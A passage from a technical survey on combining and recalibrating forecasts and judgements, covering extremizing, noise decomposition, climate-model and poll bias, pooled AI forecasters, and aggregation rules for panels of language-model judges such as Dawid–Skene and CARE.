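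Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on about a million American home loans and 73,000 used-car purchases, combining probabilities from three machine-learning programs trained on the same data. Such a set of programs resembles a pool of AI agents more than a crowd of people does. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, the method performed well on several data sets and anti-extremized between 18% and 73% of forecasts. It anti-extremized much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate, which an analyst can check without knowing any outcomes.

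An experiment on tournament data by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), reported in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, gave a similar result. They mixed people who had worked alone with people who had discussed the questions in a team, and pooled forecasts from groups of ten. One of their pooling rules treats part of the disagreement as a sign of private information and extremizes accordingly. It did well for people who had worked alone, but did worse than a simple average on a log-odds-like scale for groups made up almost entirely of teammates, because teammates had already shared what they knew and their remaining disagreement was mostly noise.

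### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can lower their Brier score by knowing more or by making fewer random errors, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues built a model that does. They give the example of predicting whether two coin tosses will both come up heads. Someone who learns the result of the first toss predicts a probability of 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. Someone who mistakenly relies on an unrelated toss makes the same two predictions just as often. Both people's predictions vary by the same amount, but only the first person's vary with the outcome. In the model, variation that tracks the outcome is information and the rest is noise.

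In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z*, which sums up all the relevant signals, is above zero. A forecaster works from a reading Z of the signals. Both are normally distributed, Z* has a variance of 1, and three numbers describe the forecaster:

- bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*;
- information, γ, is the covariance of Z and Z*;
- noise is the variance of Z minus γ.

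The forecast is Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Identification requires this assumption, because forecasters who corrected for these errors would produce the same forecasts as people with less information and no errors.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. They compared people with and without training in probability, people working alone and in teams, and "superforecasters" and other forecasters. Superforecasters were the top 2% each year, and the project put them together in elite teams. The table shows how much each improvement lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the weaker group's score.

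| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained ones | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.1% | 8.0% | 23.4% |

Reducing noise accounted for the largest part of every gain, even though the training was meant to reduce bias. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by about half, and removing all bias would cut it by about a quarter.

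The bias was still substantial. The researchers worded every outcome so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and most groups expected too much change. For untrained individuals, the fitted values imply that the events happened 18% of the time and that bias alone would have raised the average forecast to 33%. Noise raised the average further, to about 38%, because it pushes forecasts toward the middle of the scale.

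Noise in this model is broader than random error, so we can't conclude that averaging could remove half the error. It includes any variation unrelated to the outcome, even if every forecaster shares it on a given question. For example, a rumour that misleads the whole crowd about one election is noise if other rumours mislead it in the opposite direction on other questions. In the terms used for AI reports, the model's bias is overall bias, and its noise combines item-level error with random error, which is the only part that shrinks when forecasts are pooled.

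Satopää and colleagues (2022) measured how pooling affects forecast accuracy. For untrained individuals, a plain average of probabilities lowered the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information, a net improvement of about 0.05. The added bias arose because averaging on the probability scale pulls forecasts toward 0.5. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 brought only a small further improvement and did not reduce this bias. Averaging on a transformed scale almost eliminated the added bias but left the individuals' original bias. The extremizing rule, which moves forecasts away from 0.5, also reduced the original bias, particularly for forecasts made long before the outcome. It worked because the individual forecasts happened to be too close to 0.5, not because it modelled bias. On questions where people were overconfident, the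 same rule would have made the bias worse.

### Predictions about other people's answers

Extremizing strengthens whatever the crowd already believes, so it cannot help when the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method that aims to recover the right answer in that situation. Its best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

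Prelec and colleagues asked each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others would answer. People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know about Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia, because they recognise the mistake as a natural one. Suppose 65% vote yes and predict on average that 90% will do so, while the 35% who vote no predict 80%. The average prediction for yes is

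0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 80% = 86.5%

Yes received 65% of the vote and no received 35%, but people had predicted that only 13.5% would vote no. The "surprisingly popular" rule therefore picks no, even though most people voted yes.

The rule can also pick the majority answer. If 65% vote yes on another question and people predict only 55%, the rule picks yes. Prelec and colleagues tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, doctors' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across these subjects, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

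The rule works only if some people have evidence that most lack and understand what the others are likely to think. The proof also assumes a large group of people who reason correctly from a common starting point and whose evidence is independent given the true answer. If nobody had heard of Harrisburg, the few who voted no would be guessing, and their predictions would not be informative. A pool of AI agents could therefore benefit only if some are better informed than the rest, which needs to be tested by experiment.

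Palley and Soll (2019) apply a similar idea to numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. They are concerned that averaging gives shared evidence too much weight. If a hundred analysts read the same report and each also does some independent research, the report influences all hundred estimates, although it is only one piece of evidence.

In a simple version of their model, everyone sees a shared signal s and gives it weight 1 − w, and gives weight w to their own private evidence. The private evidence is right on average, so in a large group its mean is close to the truth θ. The average estimate is then

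x̄ = (1 − w)s + wθ

Each person also predicts the average of the others' estimates. They know s, and their best guess about other people's private evidence is their own estimate, so the average prediction is

z̄ = (1 − w)s + wx̄

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x̄ − z̄ = w(θ − x̄). The average estimate therefore differs from the average prediction in the direction of the truth, and

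θ = x̄ + (x̄ − z̄)/w

If a report suggests 70 when the truth is 50, and w is one half, the average estimate is 60 and the average prediction is 65. The formula with the correct w gives 60 − 5/0.5 = 50. Usually nobody knows w, and Palley and Soll propose a cautious version that leaves it out and adjusts the average estimate by x̄ − z̄ alone. Here that gives 55, which removes half the error. Since w is at most 1, the cautious version cannot overshoot if the model holds.

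The correction works by detecting private evidence that the average has diluted. Identical agents have no private evidence, so their predictions match their estimates and the correction leaves the average unchanged.

### Climate models that share code

As with language models, a limited number of teams build climate models, often borrow one another's code, and check their models against the same observations. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors of 24 models in simulating twentieth-century climate. They estimated that the 24 were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent models. Models from the same research centre were especially alike, but this did not explain all of the overlap.

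A simple remedy is to give less weight to models that have close relatives in the pool. Knutti and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, combine this with a weight for accuracy. The weight of model i, before the weights are scaled to add up to one, is

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's simulation and the observed climate, Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The constant σ_D sets how quickly a model's weight falls as Dᵢ grows, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to be treated as related.

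The numerator is near 1 for a model that matches the observations and near zero for one that does not. The denominator is about 1 for a model unlike any other. If three models are identical, the distances between them are zero, so each has a denominator of about 3 and the three together get the weight of one model. Adding copies of a model would therefore not increase its influence, whereas in a plain average it does.

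The denominator has a weakness, because it measures the similarity of the models' outputs rather than of their errors. Two models can be close together because they share code or because both are close to the truth, and the formula lowers their weight in either case. The user also has to choose σ_D and σ_S. A common way to test the choice is to treat one model as the real world and see how well the weighted others predict it. This guards against giving too much weight to a few models, but it cannot reveal an error that all of them share, because the model standing in for reality has the same error.

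Brunner and colleagues (2020) used weights of this kind in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*. The models came from CMIP6, the international comparison that supplied the newest generation, and several had warmed faster over recent decades than the real climate. In a scenario with very high emissions, the plain average of 33 models projected 4.1°C of warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100, while the weighted average projected 3.7°C. Weighting could lower the projection because the models warmed at different rates and comparison with past temperatures identified the ones that warmed too fast.

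In its earlier reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) based its projections of global temperature mainly on the spread of model results. By its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the models disagreed widely about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, with values from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The panel assessed sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, including the observed warming since the nineteenth century, the climates of the distant past and the physics of processes such as cloud formation. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Its temperature projections combined this assessment with model results adjusted to fit past warming.

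For regional effects, the panel often reported what happens at a given level of global warming, such as 2°C, instead of in a given year. A model that warms too fast reaches 2°C too early, but its rainfall pattern at that point may still be useful. Reporting by warming level avoids the timing error without requiring an estimate of it, but does not correct errors in the pattern.

This correction required the outside evidence. Climate scientists also benefit from physical laws that stay the same while they improve their models. An evaluator of AI judges has no comparable constant when both the judges and the texts they grade keep changing.

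### Election polls

Polls show what happens to a correction when the shared error changes. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 American polls with the results of 608 state-level elections held between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign. Their root-mean-square error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the pollsters' published margins of error implied.

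A poll's published margin of error covers only the random error from interviewing a sample of voters. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues split the polling error in each election into a bias shared by all its polls and a variance between them. The shared bias averaged about 2 percentage points, ignoring its direction. They suggest it arises because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote. The polls also varied more than simple random sampling would predict. Averaging many polls reduces that variation but not the shared bias, so an error of about 2 points typically remains.

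Subtracting the bias measured at one election from the polls at the next can make them less accurate. Before the 2012 US presidential election, the final RealClearPolitics average of national polls had Barack Obama ahead by 0.7 points, and he won by 3.9. An analyst who concluded that polls understate the Democratic lead by 3.2 points would have added that much in 2016, when the average had Hillary Clinton ahead by 3.2 points. She won the popular vote by 2.1, so the correction would have increased the error from 1.1 points to 4.3.

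Identifying a cause of shared bias is not always enough to correct it. After the 2016 US election, the American Association for Public Opinion Research concluded that many state polls had included too many university graduates, who favoured Clinton, and had not adjusted for it. Most pollsters made that adjustment in 2020. In its next review, the association found that national polls had overstated Joe Biden's lead by 3.9 points on average, a larger error in the same direction, and that education did not explain it.

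A short calculation shows when last time's bias is worth subtracting. Suppose the bias averages zero over many elections and has a variance of b², and that the biases at successive elections have a correlation of ρ. Without a correction, the mean squared error from bias is b². Subtracting the whole of the previous bias changes it to

2(1 − ρ)b²

Subtracting the whole previous bias reduces the mean squared error only if ρ, the correlation between successive biases, is greater than one half. If successive biases are uncorrelated, it doubles the mean squared error. Subtracting only the fraction ρ of the previous bias changes the mean squared error from b² to (1 − ρ²)b², which is never worse than making no correction. But at ρ = 0.5, this removes only a quarter of the mean squared error.

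The safer correction requires a good estimate of ρ, and the data for estimating it accumulate slowly. Hundreds of polls can measure the bias at one election precisely, but they provide only one observation of how that bias changes between elections. The same problem arises when a correction fitted to one version of a language model is applied to its successor. Thousands of checked answers from the old version give a precise estimate of its bias but little information about how much of that bias the new version shares.

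## Experiments that recalibrate AI forecasts

Forecasting suits experiments on pooling because researchers can learn the true answers simply by waiting, often only months. Researchers can pool several models' forecasts, adjust the result and score it against what happened.

In an early experiment in late 2023, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues pooled forecasts from 12 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, without adjusting them (*Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, 2024). They asked each model 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, repeating each question three times, and took the median of all the answers to each question. These medians had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters and 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

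The experiment had so few questions that it could rule out only a difference of more than about 0.08 between the two crowds. A difference of 0.08 is larger than the models' lead over always answering 0.5. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, but its advantage over the pool was not statistically significant.

The models also leaned toward "yes". Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Chance alone could produce a 12-point gap on 31 questions, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found the same lean on 568 questions, where forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were too high by an average of 12, 7 and 14 points. Subtracting an average error of 12 points from every forecast would lower the Brier score by 0.12², or about 0.014.

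### Search, averaging and a fixed stretch

The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater and described in November 2025, corrects for hedging instead. Its ten agents, all runs of OpenAI's o3 model, search for information and make forecasts, and a supervisor investigates their disagreements. The system uses the supervisor's forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the mean of the ten agents' forecasts. It then multiplies the log-odds of the resulting forecast by √3, or about 1.73.

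| Version | Brier score on 498 questions |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs with search | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor's forecast | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, stretched by √3 | 0.1076 |

Averaging ten runs lowered the score by 0.0042, and stretching the mean lowered it by another 0.0064. The supervisor improved on the mean by only 0.0015. The complete system with the supervisor scored 0.1076, the same as the stretched mean, so it is unclear whether the supervisor still helps once the forecasts have been stretched. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that a similar supervisor did worse than a plain mean in preliminary runs of a different system.

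Alur and colleagues took the factor of √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory to avoid fitting it to the test questions. In hindsight, the best factor was 2.27. When a system is tested on past events, its searches can leak the outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results did so. Replacing the forecasts with 0.5 on the questions most suspected of leaks raised the Brier score by only 0.0007.

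### How AI forecasters compare with people and markets

The median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same 498 questions, statistically indistinguishable from the AIA Forecaster's 0.1076. Stretching improves human forecasts too, but the AI system still scored better even when Alur and colleagues stretched the superforecasters' forecasts by the factor that worked best for them.

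The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than market prices on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, scoring 0.1258 against the market's 0.1106 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI forecast, scored 0.106, which suggests that the AI forecasts contained some information that the prices did not.

Murphy's system keeps a written summary of the evidence and a probability, and updates both as it searches. On 400 questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench, pooling five runs gave a Brier score of about 0.083. A baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, with no language model, scored about 0.104. Three systems that led the benchmark's public ranking in April 2026 did not significantly beat this baseline overall, and Murphy's system did not significantly beat it on the questions that had a market price.

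*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, June 2026) described the top systems as approaching superforecaster accuracy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that the gap to superforecasters has narrowed but not closed, though the studies it cites for this date from 2025. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

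Many forecasting systems receive a market price or a crowd forecast before they answer, which makes their own contribution hard to judge. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) addresses this by first recalibrating the outside forecasts. On 4,974 questions, the recalibrated forecasts scored 0.0757 without a language model. A learned rule that also used a language model's forecasts scored 0.0732, so the model improved the score by about 0.0025.

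### What one curve can and cannot correct

The AIA Forecaster's stretch is a special case of Platt scaling, a standard method in machine learning:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A slope a above 1 moves forecasts away from 0.5, which corrects hedging, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence. A positive intercept b moves every forecast toward "yes", and a negative one moves every forecast toward "no". With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, a forecast of 0.57 becomes 0.45 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.85. An analyst usually chooses a and b to fit past forecasts with known outcomes. The AIA Forecaster instead fixes a at √3 and b at zero.

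A recalibration curve sets the new forecast using only the old one. Suppose a model forecasts 0.7 on two questions, and the correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Any curve gives both questions the same new forecast, so it can't raise one and lower the other. A curve with a positive slope also keeps the model's ranking of events from least to most likely.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models not trained for the task by 0.077 to 0.102, but barely changed their ability to rank the items. One of them, Qwen3, still scored 0.2315 afterwards, not far below the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. Three models trained for the task improved by only 0.001 to 0.007, because their probabilities needed little adjustment.

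Stretching a forecast improves accuracy on average only if the original was too cautious. When the factor of √3 moves a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81, the squared error falls by 0.055 if the event happens and rises by 0.17 if it doesn't. The stretch therefore lowers the average squared error only if events with a forecast of 0.70 happen more than about 76% of the time, which is halfway between the old forecast and the new one.

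One of Murphy's examples shows how stretching the average can fail. Five runs estimated the probability that the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and their average was 0.57. One run noted that the site used static map images, which take a long time to update, and answered 0.28. The other four missed this, and the site did not make the change in time. Stretching the average by √3 would have raised it to 0.62, further from the truth. The useful evidence was in one run's reasoning, and no adjustment to the average could have recovered it.

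Recalibrating a single forecaster is also a poor substitute for pooling. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared recalibrated single forecasters with pairs pooled using learned weights, in 16 groups of forecasters. The best recalibrated single forecaster matched the best pair in only 2 groups.

### Learning a weight for each model

A learned pooling rule can give each model its own weight. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models, from small ones that run on a personal computer to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 254 questions came from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and the models could not search for news. Douven fitted two such rules, a logistic regression and a small neural network, to 160 questions settled before September 2025, and tested them on 94 questions settled later, after every model's training data ended.

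| Pooling rule | Brier score on 94 later questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 |

The logistic regression improved on the mean by 0.072. But the mean was so overconfident that always answering 0.5 would have improved on it by 0.063. Most of the gain could therefore have come from moving forecasts back toward 0.5. Recalibrating the mean with a single curve can also do this, but Douven did not test it.

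The regression seems to have extracted further information. Across pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, it gave the higher probability to the event that happened 63% of the time. The mean did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and no increasing curve could have improved its ranking. With 94 questions, though, the 63% is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of those nine lowered the pooled probability. As in Bates and Granger's two-forecaster case, a negative weight can cancel an error that several forecasters share. Douven found that models with more unusual errors tended to get larger weights, positive or negative (a correlation of 0.48), while the correlation between weight and individual accuracy was close to zero. Douven concludes that the regression uses differences between the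 models' errors and does not simply pick the best models. This is plausible, but with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Douven also searched for a short formula that would imitate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as well as the regression. However, the search used data that included about half of those questions. Part of the formula's success also comes from avoiding very confident forecasts, since it can only produce probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73.

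Questions already covered by the training data distorted the comparison between models. Models were right 5 to 26 percentage points more often on questions settled before their training data ended. On Douven's initial set of 208 questions, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than the average of the ten larger ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

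The same problem affects corrections. Some models might have seen the answers to the 160 questions Douven used for fitting, so the weights may partly reward memory. Remembered answers would also make confident forecasts look justified, so a curve fitted to them would leave forecasts on new questions too extreme.

### Whether people share the models' biases

Human forecasts can help correct a pool of models if people make different mistakes than the models do. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging the human and model forecasts was more accurate than letting the models revise.

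This help would be less useful if human forecasters picked up the models' biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they also moved toward the truth. After adjusting for that, a gap of 10 points between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of 0.2 points toward the models (95% interval −0.3 to 0.7). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters are also skilled and may be less inclined than most people to trust a chatbot.

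There is also some evidence that human biases influenced the models. Before ChatGPT, the human crowd already overestimated the chance of technology events by 25 points, the same amount as the models. Across five topics, the human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to be confident. If they did, human forecasts from before ChatGPT are a less independent check on the models than they appear.

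### When a correction goes stale

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the models' lean toward "yes" also varied by topic, from 7 points for geopolitics to 25 for technology. Subtracting the technology bias from geopolitical forecasts would change their average error from +7 points to −18 and raise their Brier score by about 0.025. The technology figure comes from only 24 questions, but whatever its exact value, a correction fitted to one mix of questions can be too large for another.

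AI forecasts can be either underconfident or overconfident. Alur and colleagues found that their models were underconfident, but *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* describes an earlier result in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Moving those forecasts closer to 0% or 100% would have made them worse. Murphy found both errors in a single system, which tended to be overconfident on questions from the market Polymarket and underconfident on economic and weather statistics from the database DBnomics.

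Alur and colleagues measured how well a correction works on different questions by fitting correction curves to an older benchmark and applying them to the 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Type of curve | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to an older benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| No correction | 0.1140 | 0.1140 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its benefit. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any curve that never slopes downward, lost nearly all of its benefit. The fixed factor of √3, which needed no fitting, scored 0.1076 and beat both transferred curves, but these forecasts happened to need stretching. It would have no such advantage on the Kalshi questions.

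A change of model can also make a correction unnecessary. In Murphy's preliminary tests, Platt scaling improved forecasts from the model Kimi K2.5 by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 100-point accuracy index, but it had no statistically clear benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Changing only the prompt can have a similar effect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. With the plain prompt, forecasts averaged 13.4 points from 50%. A prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning, or updating step by step on evidence, increased this to 19.9 points. For a forecast at the average distance, this is equivalent to multiplying the log-odds by about 1.5. But the more extreme forecasts were less accurate, with a Brier score 0.03 higher. A correction fitted to the plain prompt that stretches forecasts away from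 50% would have pushed them further in the wrong direction. A prompt that warned against overconfidence had almost no effect on how extreme or accurate the forecasts were.

The right recalibration curve for a pooled forecast also depends on which models are in the pool. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) points out that the best slope and intercept for an average vary with the correlation between the forecasters and how often the event happens. Adding a different kind of model can therefore require a new curve even if the existing models haven't changed.

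The obvious remedy is to keep refitting the curve and to allow different curves for different kinds of question, but each kind may have few past outcomes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* handles this by fitting one general curve and one for each group of questions, using only outcomes available at the time of the forecast. It then blends the two, giving the group's own slope and intercept a weight of

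n / (n + 50)

where n is the number of past outcomes in the group. A group with 50 outcomes gets equal weights on its own curve and the general one, and a group with 450 gets 90% of the weight on its own.

This doesn't help much when a developer replaces the model. The new model can forecast old questions immediately, but it may have seen the answers in training. Only questions settled after its training data ended provide a fair test, and few of these exist when the model is released. Until enough new outcomes arrive, the developer must choose between the old model's curve, a fixed factor and no correction.

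## Experiments with voting rules that use no known answers

Forecasters can recalibrate because they eventually learn the outcomes. A panel that grades chatbot answers usually gets no such feedback, so its designer needs a rule that uses only the judges' verdicts. Because a shared bias cannot be detected from verdicts alone, every such rule depends on an assumption about how the judges err. The researchers in this section had answer keys but used them mainly to score the rules.

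### Majority votes among small models

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared one large judge, GPT-4, with a majority vote of three smaller models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The models and human annotators each judged whether answers to factual questions matched reference answers. The table shows agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

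| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but so did its best member. Voting raised the best member's score by at most 0.014 and lowered it by 0.006 on HotpotQA. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions also depended on the prompt. Telling the model not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725.

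The best member varied from set to set, which is a reason to use a panel. Voting helped more when the judges ranked chatbots. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.883 for the best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. Judges tended to overrate their own answers, and a panel from three developers dilutes that bias because only one member has it for any given answer. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

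### Estimating each voter's error rates

A majority vote gives a poor judge as much say as a good one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each voter's reliability without an answer key. It starts by taking the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the answer, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guesses as correct, and calculate how often each voter errs.
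2. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to voters with lower estimated error rates.

The guesses are probabilities, and the steps repeat until the guesses stop changing. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the weights for yes-or-no questions. For each voter, α is the share of items with the correct answer yes on which it votes yes, and β is the share of items with the correct answer no on which it votes no. A yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by α/(1 − β), and a no vote multiplies them by (1 − α)/β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, a yes vote multiplies the odds by 4.5 and a no vote divides them by 8.

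Multiplying the odds in this way is correct only if the voters err independently given the true answer. When they don't, voters who share mistakes can appear more accurate than they are. Suppose A, B and C are copies of one model that always vote alike and are right on 70% of items. D and E err independently, and each is right on 80%. The copies win every majority vote, so the first guesses are their verdicts and their estimated accuracy is 100%. D matches the guesses when it and the copies are both right (56% of items) or both wrong (6%), so its estimated accuracy is only 62%. The next round gives the copies even more weight, and the method settles on their verdicts with complete confidence, although only 70% are right. A majority vote that counted the three copies as one voter would have been right on 86% of items.

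In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on panels of 11 to 20 open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. It beat a majority vote on three of six sets of items and lost on the other three. On online comments, it judged toxicity correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the majority. On two sets of paired chatbot answers, the majority was right about 70% of the time and the method only 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

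### Separating quality from other common factors

CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, allows for judges whose errors are related. It starts from the covariances between the judges' scores, which measure how closely each pair of judges rises and falls together from item to item. Inverting the matrix of covariances gives the precision matrix. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the entry for two judges is zero when neither judge's score helps predict the other's once all the remaining scores are known. CARE splits this matrix into two parts:

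precision matrix = S − L

Most entries of S are zero. Each nonzero entry represents a direct link between two judges, which might be two sizes of the same model. L represents a few hidden factors that each influence many judges. One should be quality, and others might be length or style. A judge's loading on a factor measures how strongly that factor influences its scores. CARE assumes the strongest factor is quality and weights each judge by its loading on that factor.

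This version, CARE-SVD, is designed for numerical scores. CARE-Tensor, which is designed for verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups with no direct links between groups. It then uses products of three scores, one from each group, which can reveal hidden factors that pairs of scores cannot.

On six sets of scored texts, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than any competing rule. The largest reduction in error relative to majority voting was 26.8%, on a set of rated chatbot answers called UltraFeedback. But majority voting is a weak way to combine numerical scores. Relative to a plain average, the reduction was 9% on UltraFeedback and ranged from 5% to 33% across the six sets. The reference scores for UltraFeedback come partly from GPT-4, which may share some of the judges' biases.

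The next table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on the six sets with two possible answers.

| Items | Majority | Mean score | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| Toxic comments | 69.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Better answer (PKU) | 70.1 | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Safer answer (PKU) | 69.8 | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
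| Human preferences (SHP) | 62.6 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the mean score on every set, by between 1 and 13 points. CARE-SVD beat it on three sets but fell 9 points below it on SHP. Zhao and colleagues tuned CARE's settings against the known answers for 15% of the data, so the gains are partly due to an answer key.

### When the strongest factor is a bias

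CARE can work without known answers because it takes the strongest factor to be quality. On the scored sets where CARE-SVD found several factors, the strongest one gave the lowest error, but Zhao and colleagues needed the true scores to show this.

They also ran CARE-SVD on a panel of ten language models, two people and two simple programs, one of which rewarded length. It correctly put length in a separate factor. On the factor it labeled as quality, the two people had loadings of 0.34, while the highest loading for a language model was 0.80. That factor may reflect what language models have in common more than what people value.

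If the strongest common factor is a bias, CARE-SVD treats the bias as quality. Zhao and colleagues simulated this with 36 judge scores per item, of which 24 depended only on a bias, 9 only on quality and 3 on both. As the bias grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell toward chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct grouping of the judges and used a small checked sample to identify which of the recovered patterns corresponded to high quality.

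A weaker bias can also go undetected. If every judge responds to length exactly half as strongly as it responds to quality, the scores contain only one common factor, a fixed mixture of the two. CARE's proof excludes this case by assuming that the loadings on different factors are orthogonal, meaning that the products of each judge's loadings on any two factors sum to zero across judges. The method also cannot detect general leniency, because leniency changes neither covariances nor correlations.

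Removing part of a bias is still useful. When Zhao and colleagues tested answers with fake citations added, the plain average of the judges' scores moved by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, while CARE-SVD's estimate moved by 0.23.

### Modelling links between pairs of judges

Balasubramanian and colleagues model the links between judges directly, with a formula that physicists first used for magnets. In an Ising model, the probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

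exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and the second sum runs over pairs of judges. hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ sets how strongly yes votes from j and k tend to occur together. If the links Wⱼₖ are the same whether the true answer is yes or no, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights fitted to account for them. If the links depend on the true answer, the best rule also gives weight to pairs of votes.

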